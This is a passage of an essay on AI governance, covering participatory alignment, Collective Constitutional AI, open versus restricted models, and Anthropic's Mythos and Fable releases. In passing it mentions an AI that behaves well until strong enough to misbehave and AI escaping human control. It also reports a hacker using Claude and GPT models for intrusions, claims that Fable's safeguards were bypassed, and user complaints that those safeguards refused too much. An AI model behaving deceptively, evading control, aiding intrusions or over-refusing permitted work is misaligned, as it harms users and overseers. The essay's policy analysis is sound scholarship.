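The book *Plurality* (2024) expands this into a political programme. Weyl, Tang and many volunteers wrote it in public and gave up the copyright so that anyone could revise or translate it. The book uses "plurality" to mean technology that helps people cooperate across their differences without erasing them. The word is also meant as a contrast to "singularity", the supposed moment when AI leaves humans behind. Siddarth and colleagues quote Tang's advice to remember that "the Plurality is here" when we hear that the singularity is near.

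*How AI Fails Us* counts AI safety, AI ethics and plans to redistribute the profits from AI as useful work, but compares them to diversifying the aristocracy of pre-revolutionary France. It argues that such work may even do harm if it makes the underlying project look respectable. The paper also thanks Andrew Critch, the safety researcher who opposed planning pivotal acts, for his comments, so the two groups were at least reading each other's work.

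Siddarth and colleagues' claim that pursuing autonomous general intelligence is unproductive has aged badly, because the general-purpose models that followed GPT-3 now complete long tasks alone and help automate AI research. Their claim about concentration has held up much better, since only a few companies can now pay for a frontier model. More seriously, they don't say what to do about a developer who ignores them. They complain that safety work is a defensive effort to contain forces that "an unscrupulous actor" might release anyway, but redirecting research money towards better projects wouldn't stop that actor either.

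### Three ways to give something up

Divya Siddarth went on to found the Collective Intelligence Project with Saffron Huang and Jasmine Wang. According to its founding paper, people who govern powerful technologies tend to assume that they must trade off progress, participation and safety. The paper describes this as a trilemma in which each of three camps gives up a different goal.

"Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety. Startups develop technology quickly, the public takes part only as customers and investors, and risks multiply. "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation by trusting a few companies or states with dangerous technology and watching everyone else. The project expects this approach to fail, as central planning has, because the people in charge can't gather the information they need and lose the public's consent. One of its examples is China's zero-Covid policy,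 which ended abruptly after protests. "Shared stagnation" gives up progress. Communities keep control of decisions but block useful inventions and underrate problems that need large-scale coordination.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is listed under authoritarian technocracy as a paper that "advocates for total global surveillance". That description is unfair because Bostrom reached no overall judgment on such surveillance. MAGIC, the plan for a single permitted laboratory, is a better example of authoritarian technocracy.

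Other safety proposals don't fit the trilemma. MIRI's draft treaty would give up a good deal of progress and leave the main decisions to two governments, sacrificing both progress and participation for safety. The Future of Life Institute's statement gives up progress but requires public support. The trilemma is more useful for describing the tradeoffs people may be tempted to make than for classifying their positions.

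The project aims to develop better ways of making collective decisions, so that people need not sacrifice any of the three goods. It seeks better methods for finding out what groups value and new kinds of institution that can act on the results. It suggests companies with capped returns, elected boards, and a collective voting process that would hold a seat on a board. This is a research programme, and the founding paper offers pilots but no evidence that the three goods are compatible. When Siddarth, Huang and Wang announced the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, they invited that community to work with them and expected "productive worldview disagreements".

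### What Tang asks of developers

Tang's 2025 essay for AI Frontiers opens with Taiwan's response to scam ads on Facebook. In March 2024, scammers were filling the site with AI-generated videos, including one of Nvidia's chief executive giving investment advice in Mandarin. The government texted 200,000 random numbers to ask what should be done. It then convened 447 people, representative of the population by age, education, region and occupation, to deliberate in groups of ten. Tang reports that new laws won unanimous support in parliament within months and that the scam ads were gone by 2025.

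This is impressive if the account is accurate, but it comes from the minister who was responsible. Fraud is also an easier subject than most, because hardly anybody is in favour of it. People who answer a text message from the government may also trust the government more than their neighbours do, even if the two groups match in age and occupation.

Tang concludes that a small group can't define good behaviour for everyone's AI. She compares today's labs to the social media companies of the 2010s, whose central moderation teams failed to stop the Myanmar military's disinformation against the Rohingya. She thinks Community Notes, which Vitalik Buterin also admires, worked better because it gave users some of the power to correct posts.

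Tang's proposals would require a developer to publish a plain-language specification of how its model should behave and to record every revision, as programmers do with open-source code. The model would cite the clause that guided an answer, so that outsiders could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Users could take their data and history to a competitor. Communities could adapt assistants to their own dialects and customs, and training would reward answers that people with opposing views all find reasonable. Some companies already publish specifications, and Tang says the citations are being tested in prototypes.

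The first two requirements are easy to meet, but they give the public more information than power, since the company still writes the specification. Citations may also be unreliable, because a model can cite a clause that had little to do with how it produced the answer. Portability gives users more power by letting them leave if they are dissatisfied. Assistants that communities can adapt give the public the most power, since a community can overrule the developer's defaults for its own members. Tang admits that open models also make misuse easier, and relies on citizen-led integrity checks to limit it.

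"Alignment" has two meanings in this debate. Tang mostly means choosing what an AI should value, a choice on which a few researchers in California have no special authority. Eliezer Yudkowsky mostly means getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal reliably. An assembly can't do that by voting, and a community with its own assistant would need the same technical solution as OpenAI. Tang does warn that inattentive development could let systems "escape meaningful human control". Feedback from many places might reveal failures that a lab would miss, but it would help less with an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to misbehave.

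### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The most careful test of public input so far is a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. It used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles. The model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, an AI judges which answer better fits a given principle, and further training makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. Anthropic normally wrote the principles itself, but in this experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), members of the public wrote them.

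They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's system didn't let them match by race. They also screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT at the time, so the filter may have excluded many people who would later have to live with the technology.

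Participants used Polis, an online tool that Taiwan had used for public consultations. Each person saw short statements about how an AI should behave and voted to agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add statements for others to vote on. The organizers started the process with 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

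The researchers kept only 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they judged irrelevant. One removed statement would have had the AI report illegal activity, which the model had no means of doing. These reasons are sensible, but in applying them the researchers also decided which matters the public could give input on.

To choose among the remaining statements, the software sorted voters into two groups whose members tended to vote alike, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement backed by 95% of the larger group and half of the smaller one would have support from about 79% of voters but score only 0.475. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so even a statement backed by 90% of one group and 80% of the other, which scores 0.72, would just miss it.

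*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment but describes it as a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because a bare majority could not get a statement through if the other group disliked it. Smaller minorities had much less protection. A statement rejected by 5% of all voters, all of them in the smaller group, and accepted by everyone else would still score about 0.86 and enter the constitution.

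The researchers kept the 95 highest-scoring ideas from the public to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so that the two documents would be comparable. They did not base the cut-off on how much agreement a principle should need. They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. Anthropic had drawn on documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while most of the public's principles had no obvious source. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the AI easy to understand and adaptable for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what an AI should do, whereas Anthropic's more often described what an AI should avoid.

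Voters mostly agreed with one another. On the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points (for example, 87.5% agreeing and 12.5% disagreeing). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public input could rise above party politics. That may be true for general principles, but people who agree that an AI should be unbiased can still disagree about whether a particular answer is biased, and participants saw no examples of the model's behaviour.

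### What the tests found

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. The two models were almost identical in general ability. The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, while Anthropic's scored 72.4% and 85.2%. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness.

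The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution mentioned and Anthropic's did not. This is the clearest evidence that the public's choices changed the model.

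On a survey of political opinions, the public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think it declined to give opinions more often, which would fit the principles about impartiality. The constitution came from a representative sample, but people may not want an AI to share their politics.

The two models' harmlessness scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to raters preferring one model in about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely significant, and it is unclear which model did better because the paper labels the score as harmfulness in one place and harmlessness in another.

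The models also responded differently. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists accept that it was real, while Anthropic's refused to answer. When asked whether to legalize murder, the public's model advised against it, and Anthropic's declined to discuss the subject.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests directly measured whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. This matters for legitimacy as well as safety, because the public gains little from voting for a rule if the model ignores it. The experiment also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. There was only one training run for each constitution, so it is difficult to know how much the results would vary if the experiment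 were repeated.

The experiment answers one practical objection, that ordinary people would write rules that ruined the product. Participants produced usable principles, and the resulting model was about as capable as Anthropic's. The experiment provides almost no evidence about catastrophic risk, since nobody asked participants how fast to build AI or when to stop.

### What followed

Other developers and governments tried similar projects, often called "alignment assemblies". In 2023 OpenAI funded experiments in democratic ways to govern AI behaviour and invited Siddarth and Huang to open its new forum, as described in OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. Taiwan held online and in-person discussions in which people responded to statements such as "AI development should be slowed down by governments". Tang said the aim was to let the people themselves,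 and "not just a few engineers in the top labs", decide how AI should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project scaled up its partnerships with labs and governments in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*.

The effect on commercial models seems to have been small. In its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic reported adding one principle from the experiment to Claude's constitution, which encourages respect for disability rights. Company staff still do at least some of the drafting. Joe Carlsmith said in a talk at Yale in March 2026 that he had helped write Claude's constitution (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026).

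Public input does not appear to bind any leading developer today. The Collective Intelligence Project writes in its Mozilla Foundation profile that oversight "exists in principle, but usable leverage remains limited". The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that began publishing in 2026, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, which implies they are not there yet.

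At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a body to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that the public has no part in either. The companies say they modelled the body on the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but nobody would supervise the labs the way a federal agency supervises the brokers.

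Austin also cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. People might answer differently after deliberating in an assembly than they do in a quick poll. But if the polls are roughly right, giving the American public a binding say would slow AI down, and people in the safety camp who assume that participation reduces safety are wrong, at least for now.

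### Deciding without building

Public participation and decentralized development are separate demands, and a developer can meet one without the other. In the 2023 experiment, the public helped decide how a model should behave, but one company built it, and nobody else needed chips, weights or engineers. Conversely, thousands of people can modify an open-weight model even if the company that released it chose its default values without consulting anyone.

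Someone who wants only public input could accept a single AGI project if a citizens' assembly had real authority over it. MAGIC or Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" could add such an assembly while keeping central control of the weights. This would not satisfy someone who wants many independent developers, because the assembly could be captured or dissolved, and there would be no competing developer to turn to.

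Tang wants people to have control over models of their own as well as a vote on models built by others. She treats these as separate demands in her warning to the AI Now Institute about "the sovereignty of alignment". *How AI Fails Us* is stricter, since it objects to concentrated AI even when well-meaning people add public oversight. By that standard, the experiment Siddarth ran with Anthropic two years after the paper was a reform that might make control by a small elite look respectable.

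Critics usually object that such exercises consult the public without giving it power. Anthropic and its partners chose the participants, the opening statements, the rules for removing statements and the number of principles, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover decisions about how a company is organized or governed, and that it could do harm by distracting people from those decisions.

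Supporters of participatory AI reply that public input is meant to be only one part of democratic governance. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* says that democracy is "more than deliberation, public input, or elections", and the project's plans for elected boards and new kinds of company are meant to supply the authority that input alone lacks. Tang told the law professor Lawrence Lessig, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that the people closest to the harm should be able to flag it, seek redress and realign the model.

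Taiwan's scam assembly is the best evidence for this reply, because its work ended in law. Facebook didn't have to follow the 447 citizens' recommendations until parliament legislated. An assembly that only advises a company depends on that company's goodwill, however fair the assembly is. A legislature can punish a company for disobeying, so advising one gives an assembly more power, provided the legislature listens and can enforce its laws against the company.

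The most ambitious proposal tries to reach beyond a single country. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Tang propose that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of labs and governments, set the pace of frontier development. Like Carlsmith, they think the race is a stag hunt. The players lack assurance that the others will hold back, and providing it requires both inspection and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators who are engaged by the labs and apply the labs' own definitions of danger can't reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang conclude that the frontier can slow down without "a single world power" in control of it.

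Such an assembly is a real alternative to MIRI's council of two governments, and it would give other countries much more of a voice. But it works only if the race is a stag hunt and both governments believe in the danger. Membership would also be awkward. If seats followed population, an assembly of 1,000 would have about 170 members from China, who might not be free to disagree with their government, and about 40 from the United States, which has the most to give up.

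Assemblies are also poorly suited to safety decisions that are urgent and secret, because they deliberate slowly and in public. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic took effect in about a day, while Taiwan's laws took months. A citizens' assembly could still set rules in advance, such as what evidence a company needs before a release, and leave a regulator to apply them.

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* argues that no arrangement of community bodies can undo the concentration of frontier development, and that community-run models will never match those of the leading labs. But it argues that many institutions governing how people use AI could together act as a counterweight, because a lab would have to satisfy all of them instead of capturing one regulator. The essay leaves the security of model weights and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to governments.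 Under this more modest form of participation, a hospital or school board could refuse a model that didn't meet its terms but couldn't stop a lab from training one.

### What exists outside the frontier

*Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, which Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen wrote for the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026, maps the alternatives that people have built. It draws on 36 interviews, nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards, and three case studies by organizations that built such alternatives, including the Ethereum Foundation.

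Vance-Law and Bligen find that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and don't depend on matching the frontier. Most of the interviewees build or study such projects and have reason to think well of them, and a system can work without having many users. The interviewees' admission about chips and training is more credible because they would have liked to report the opposite.

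The disagreement centers on the two layers that remain concentrated, which matter most to people who fear losing control of a superintelligence. Vance-Law and Bligen observe that most of the alternatives lie outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems. A limit on only the largest training runs would therefore not affect most of these projects. But a town that ran its own assistant under its own rules would be no safer if someone else's frontier system escaped control.

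## Who gets access: open weights and restricted models

A town can run its own assistant only if someone has published a model it can download. Legislators, companies and governments have already had to decide whether developers may publish very capable models, and who may use the ones they don't publish.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and modified versions that cost more than $10 million to produce. The bill would have required developers to test these models for safety before releasing them, and made developers liable if they took too little care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

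Many opponents called the bill a threat to open source. Its duty of care would have been a bigger legal risk for companies that publish their weights than for those that keep them, because a company can't repair a weak safeguard or cut off a dangerous customer after publishing. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin rejected the claim that the bill threatened open source, because its thresholds exempted almost everybody. Even Llama 3, Meta's leading open model at the time, probably cost too little to be covered. Universities and startups therefore had little to fear from the bill, though a company that wanted to publish a frontier-sized model might have had more.

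Buterin later decided that the cost thresholds were the bill's real weakness, partly because developers were starting to spend a larger share of their money on running models rather than training them. He would rather make users liable, since pressure on developers encourages them to close their models and check their customers' identities. He also suggests a "tax" on control, which would require developers that keep control of their models to use some of that control for public purposes. Many in the safety camp would put the heavier duty on developers that give up control, because nobody can undo that decision.

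### What publishing the weights changes

When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can study the model without asking the company. Asawa and Gonzalez warn that fewer and fewer people outside the private labs know how the most capable systems are made, what they can do and how they are aligned. Published weights help researchers study a model's capabilities and alignment, but they don't reveal how the company trained it.

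Published weights also make users independent of the developer. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, hundreds of millions of people lost access to it. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have been affected. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, whereas people who run a model themselves don't have to give their data to anyone.

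The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer can't recall the model or make its safeguards last. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the safeguards on open-weight models ineffective and easy to remove. Asawa and Gonzalez say nobody has found a way to enforce safeguards after release. Anyone who publishes a model should therefore assume that some people will use it without safeguards.

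Closed models give defenders some extra time, but not much. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on Barry's index of cyber skills was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months. Six to seven months earlier was late March or April, around when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. The dates alone don't show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview or only with the weaker models before it.

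There is less evidence about actual harm, and some of the clearest involves closed models. Uren describes a report by OALABS Research on a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of only ten violations. Uren attributes this to the models being unable to distinguish legitimate security work from crime without information about the user's intentions. He thinks the hacker could now do as well with an open model run locally.

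This case shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse, but it doesn't show that open models are equally safe. Anthropic and OpenAI could at least have closed the hacker's accounts. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with any company, so researchers will probably miss more of the harm that open models do. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* similarly notes that the lack of visible disasters could mean that safeguards are working, that most break-ins remain hidden, or that criminals are slow to change their habits.

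Uren concludes that keeping dangerous models from criminals is an "unwinnable battle" and that governments should improve security instead. He may be right that criminals will eventually get these models, but delaying them is still valuable if defenders use the time well. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to try to give defenders that time.

### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to reach this level soon and wanted the owners of important software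 to fix its flaws before then.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All are American, and all but the Linux Foundation are large companies. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this arrangement "differential access".

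On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company first worked with its partners, the security industry and the US government, and that each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

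Limiting access to organizations with large systems is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with few users. A repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs the update, including people who have never heard of Mythos. But it doesn't fix software that a regional hospital wrote for itself, and a country of five million people would rarely have a system large enough to qualify for access.

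Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. The 200 it had admitted were at most one in a thousand. Vetting also becomes less useful as the list grows. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of letting a criminal use its access, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be 18% with 200 organisations, 86% with 2,000, and nearly 100% with 200,000. At the scale Anthropic expects, the model's safeguards would have to prevent most of the misuse that vetting prevents now.

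In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply, but the company still decides who qualifies.

### What the defenders fixed

Within weeks, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

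Progress was much slower in open-source software, where many maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 projects itself. Of 1,752 apparently serious flaws that security firms or its own staff checked, 91% were real and 62% were as serious as they looked. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers were also so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

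Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes in Anthropic's public figures. Less than 1% of the findings had been fixed, but most had not yet reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn or marked as duplicates. The 202 fixes evidently exclude repairs that partners made to their own software, since Mozilla alone made 271.

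Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model weaker than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code. It doesn't say how serious these flaws were, so they may not be comparable with the Mythos findings. Still, staff to write and install repairs seem to have mattered more than access to the strongest model, so early access does little for a project without them.

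The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it strange that maintainers had patched so little, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details. The company has a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could use them. For many of these flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The code reveals nothing about the document's contents but won't match an altered version. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use the hash to check that it existed in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious.

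### How exceptional the model was

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) partly supports him. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, and concludes that Mythos Preview was a clear advance only in exploiting them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

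The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms overall and better judgments of severity, which save human reviewers time.

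If Epoch AI is right, the restriction harmed excluded defenders less than it first appears, because they could already find many flaws with public models. It also denied attackers the skill in which Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. This is a strong argument for what Anthropic did in April, but it holds only until other developers catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to do so within six to twelve months.

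### Release, recall and return

On 2 June Anthropic also wrote that it did not yet have safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. It limited another new model, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners.

In its statement on the June order, Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a way around them that worked across a wide range of tasks. Anthropic expected somebody eventually would, and relied on monitoring to catch them. Many users complained that the safeguards already blocked too much.

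The government ordered the restriction three days after the launch. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. This is the company's own account, but if it is accurate, the restriction protected hardly anyone.

Mythos 5 returned first, to a select group of government-approved organisations, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. In return, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the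 government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick's use of the word, unlike Audrey Tang's or Eliezer Yudkowsky's, makes one country's interests the standard for a product sold around the world. In April, Anthropic chose the users of Mythos Preview after talking to officials, but by the end of June officials were approving users themselves.

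### The withheld cryptographic findings

On 5 December 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each company's researchers had independently discovered that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet have weaknesses. The problem lies in the mathematics itself, so it has always been there. The companies would not share details of the weaknesses even with a list of partners.

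Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the weaknesses they had discovered to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the public faces no immediate threat, and that newer post-quantum standards from the US agency NIST use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

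The public had already received confusing warnings. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint notice from the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets.

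The companies had a good reason to keep their methods secret, because publishing them would have helped attackers immediately, while replacing cryptography takes years. Defenders can also adopt the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. But the companies didn't name the affected algorithms, which makes it harder for others to decide what to replace first. Bitcoin, for example, relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner authorised a payment, and the companies didn't say in their joint statement whether that is affected.

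The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of how long secrecy might protect people. If the companies immediately released the models responsible, and open-weight models matched them six or seven months later, as they do on cyber skills, anyone could download a similar model by about June or July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would just have finished their own move, but an organisation on a schedule of several years would be far too late. The estimate is rough because finding weaknesses in mathematics is a different skill from those Barry's index measures.

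### A head start for whom?

People who find a software flaw usually tell its maker and wait 90 days before publishing the details, because attackers can exploit a flaw faster than users can install a fix. With Glasswing, Anthropic applied the same idea to the tool that finds the flaws. On this view, differential access is ordinary good security practice, and releasing the tool to everyone at once would have given it to attackers too.

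Critics can reply that the 90-day rule, unlike the newer arrangements, sets a deadline and treats large and small software makers alike. Glasswing began without a date for everyone else to get the same tools, and the December statement doesn't say when the companies will publish their findings. The Rupture Brief describes knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails as "the private holding" of two labs and the officials they consult.

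The government's dual role makes this worse. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it could exploit a weakness that other countries don't know about. The public record doesn't show that it plans to use these findings that way, but a foreign government would be foolish to ignore the possibility.

The evidence supports Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview better than it supports how the company and the government chose the users. Mozilla and other partners fixed many flaws before comparable models became widely available. Defenders could have had a similar head start if an independent body had applied published criteria and heard appeals from organisations that Anthropic turned down. Anthropic itself wrote in April that an independent body might be the best place for this work in the medium term.

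### Naam's case for broad access

Ramez Naam would let almost everyone have these tools. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, a November interview, Naam (2026) says broad access is the best way for defenders to get "tools to make their own sites more secure". His argument applies directly to the hospital that Glasswing left out. The 2,100 repairs by ordinary business customers give his claim some support, although those customers used a closed model with safeguards, not open weights.

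Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and moved to the United States at three. His father learned how much the Egyptian government had lied only after reading uncensored books in America. Naam agrees that people from such backgrounds often fear concentrated power more than dispersed power.

He considers several competing closed labs much less risky than one, and says open weights add to the benefit. Someone could therefore accept his argument for competition and still oppose publishing the most dangerous models. But the events of June show a limit to competition among American labs as a protection. A customer who lost Fable could switch to OpenAI, but the same government was asking OpenAI to restrict its newest model too. Only a model the customer already had would have been beyond the government's reach.

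Naam accepts that people will misuse open models, as they have misused every other technology, but he argues that the proposed solutions could lead to totalitarianism. When the interviewer asked what would change his mind, he said he would have to be convinced that a single AI model could create a serious risk of human extinction. That answer identifies what the disagreement depends on, which makes it more useful than his earlier demand that the other side prove its case. Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into computers isn't enough to meet his condition, though the same skill would help an AI trying to escape human control.

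In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Michael Dickens (2026) shares Naam's fear but doubts his remedy. Dickens wants a pause on frontier development and discusses broad access only as a contingency plan. He expects that once superintelligence exists, people will keep their civil liberties only if whoever controls it allows them to. He thinks giving everyone a personal AI might preserve the balance of power, but only if it is done deliberately and gradually. Equal access would also give everyone a dangerous technology, and he warns that spreading AI raises the risk of a catastrophe caused by competition.

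### Between secrecy and open release

Asawa and Gonzalez reject the choice between consolidated power and unsafe open models. They think the labs' safety concerns are valid, but they don't want policymakers to take the labs' advice at face value, because the same arguments can be used to limit competition. They also think open weights don't solve the problem. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model and then give it away. A government that restricts Mythos-class models even when they have safeguards is unlikely to permit equally capable models without them. Weaker open models would avoid the danger but leave the frontier labs with most of their power.

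Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) likewise argues that access to powerful AI need not be limited to the government and a few labs. Asawa and Gonzalez go further and sketch institutions that could share knowledge without publishing every model. These institutions would have permanent funding from governments, industry and philanthropists. Their researchers would work at the frontier, study safety, train other researchers and advise policymakers, without depending on a lab for their salaries.

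They compare this with patents, which give inventors temporary protection in exchange for publishing how an invention works, and with medicine, where a company can develop a drug but can't approve it alone. Even during secret nuclear weapons programmes, they argue, enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge government policy. They fear that independent scientists are already less able to do this with AI.

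Such an institution could have helped in both of the year's big disputes over access. Its researchers could have examined a sample of the flaws Anthropic had not published and told the public whether they were as serious as the company said, which would have answered Schneier. In December, independent cryptographers could have checked whether the companies were withholding more than security required.

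A leading lab now spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, so a new public institution could hardly train its own frontier models and would have to study the labs' models instead. Asawa and Gonzalez complain that the labs currently decide which outside evaluators get access, what they may study and how much they may publish. They want standards for this but don't say who would enforce them. Without a legal right to inspect the models, the new institution would also depend on the labs' permission.

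## Does the disagreement explain the distrust?

Many people in the two camps doubt each other's motives as well as policies. One possible explanation is that the safety camp keeps proposing to concentrate control of AI, which is what the participatory camp fears most. If that explains most of the distrust, the distrust should have grown after such proposals appeared, people's views on centralization should predict their camp, and their accusations should mostly concern control over AI.

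The timing fits this explanation poorly. Two well-documented quarrels ran from 2019 to 2021, but Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC in 2023, and MIRI published its draft treaty in 2025. Critics did have earlier work to object to, since Nick Bostrom had already written about singletons and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* came out in 2019, but in both quarrels they objected to many other things.

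### Weyl against the technocrats

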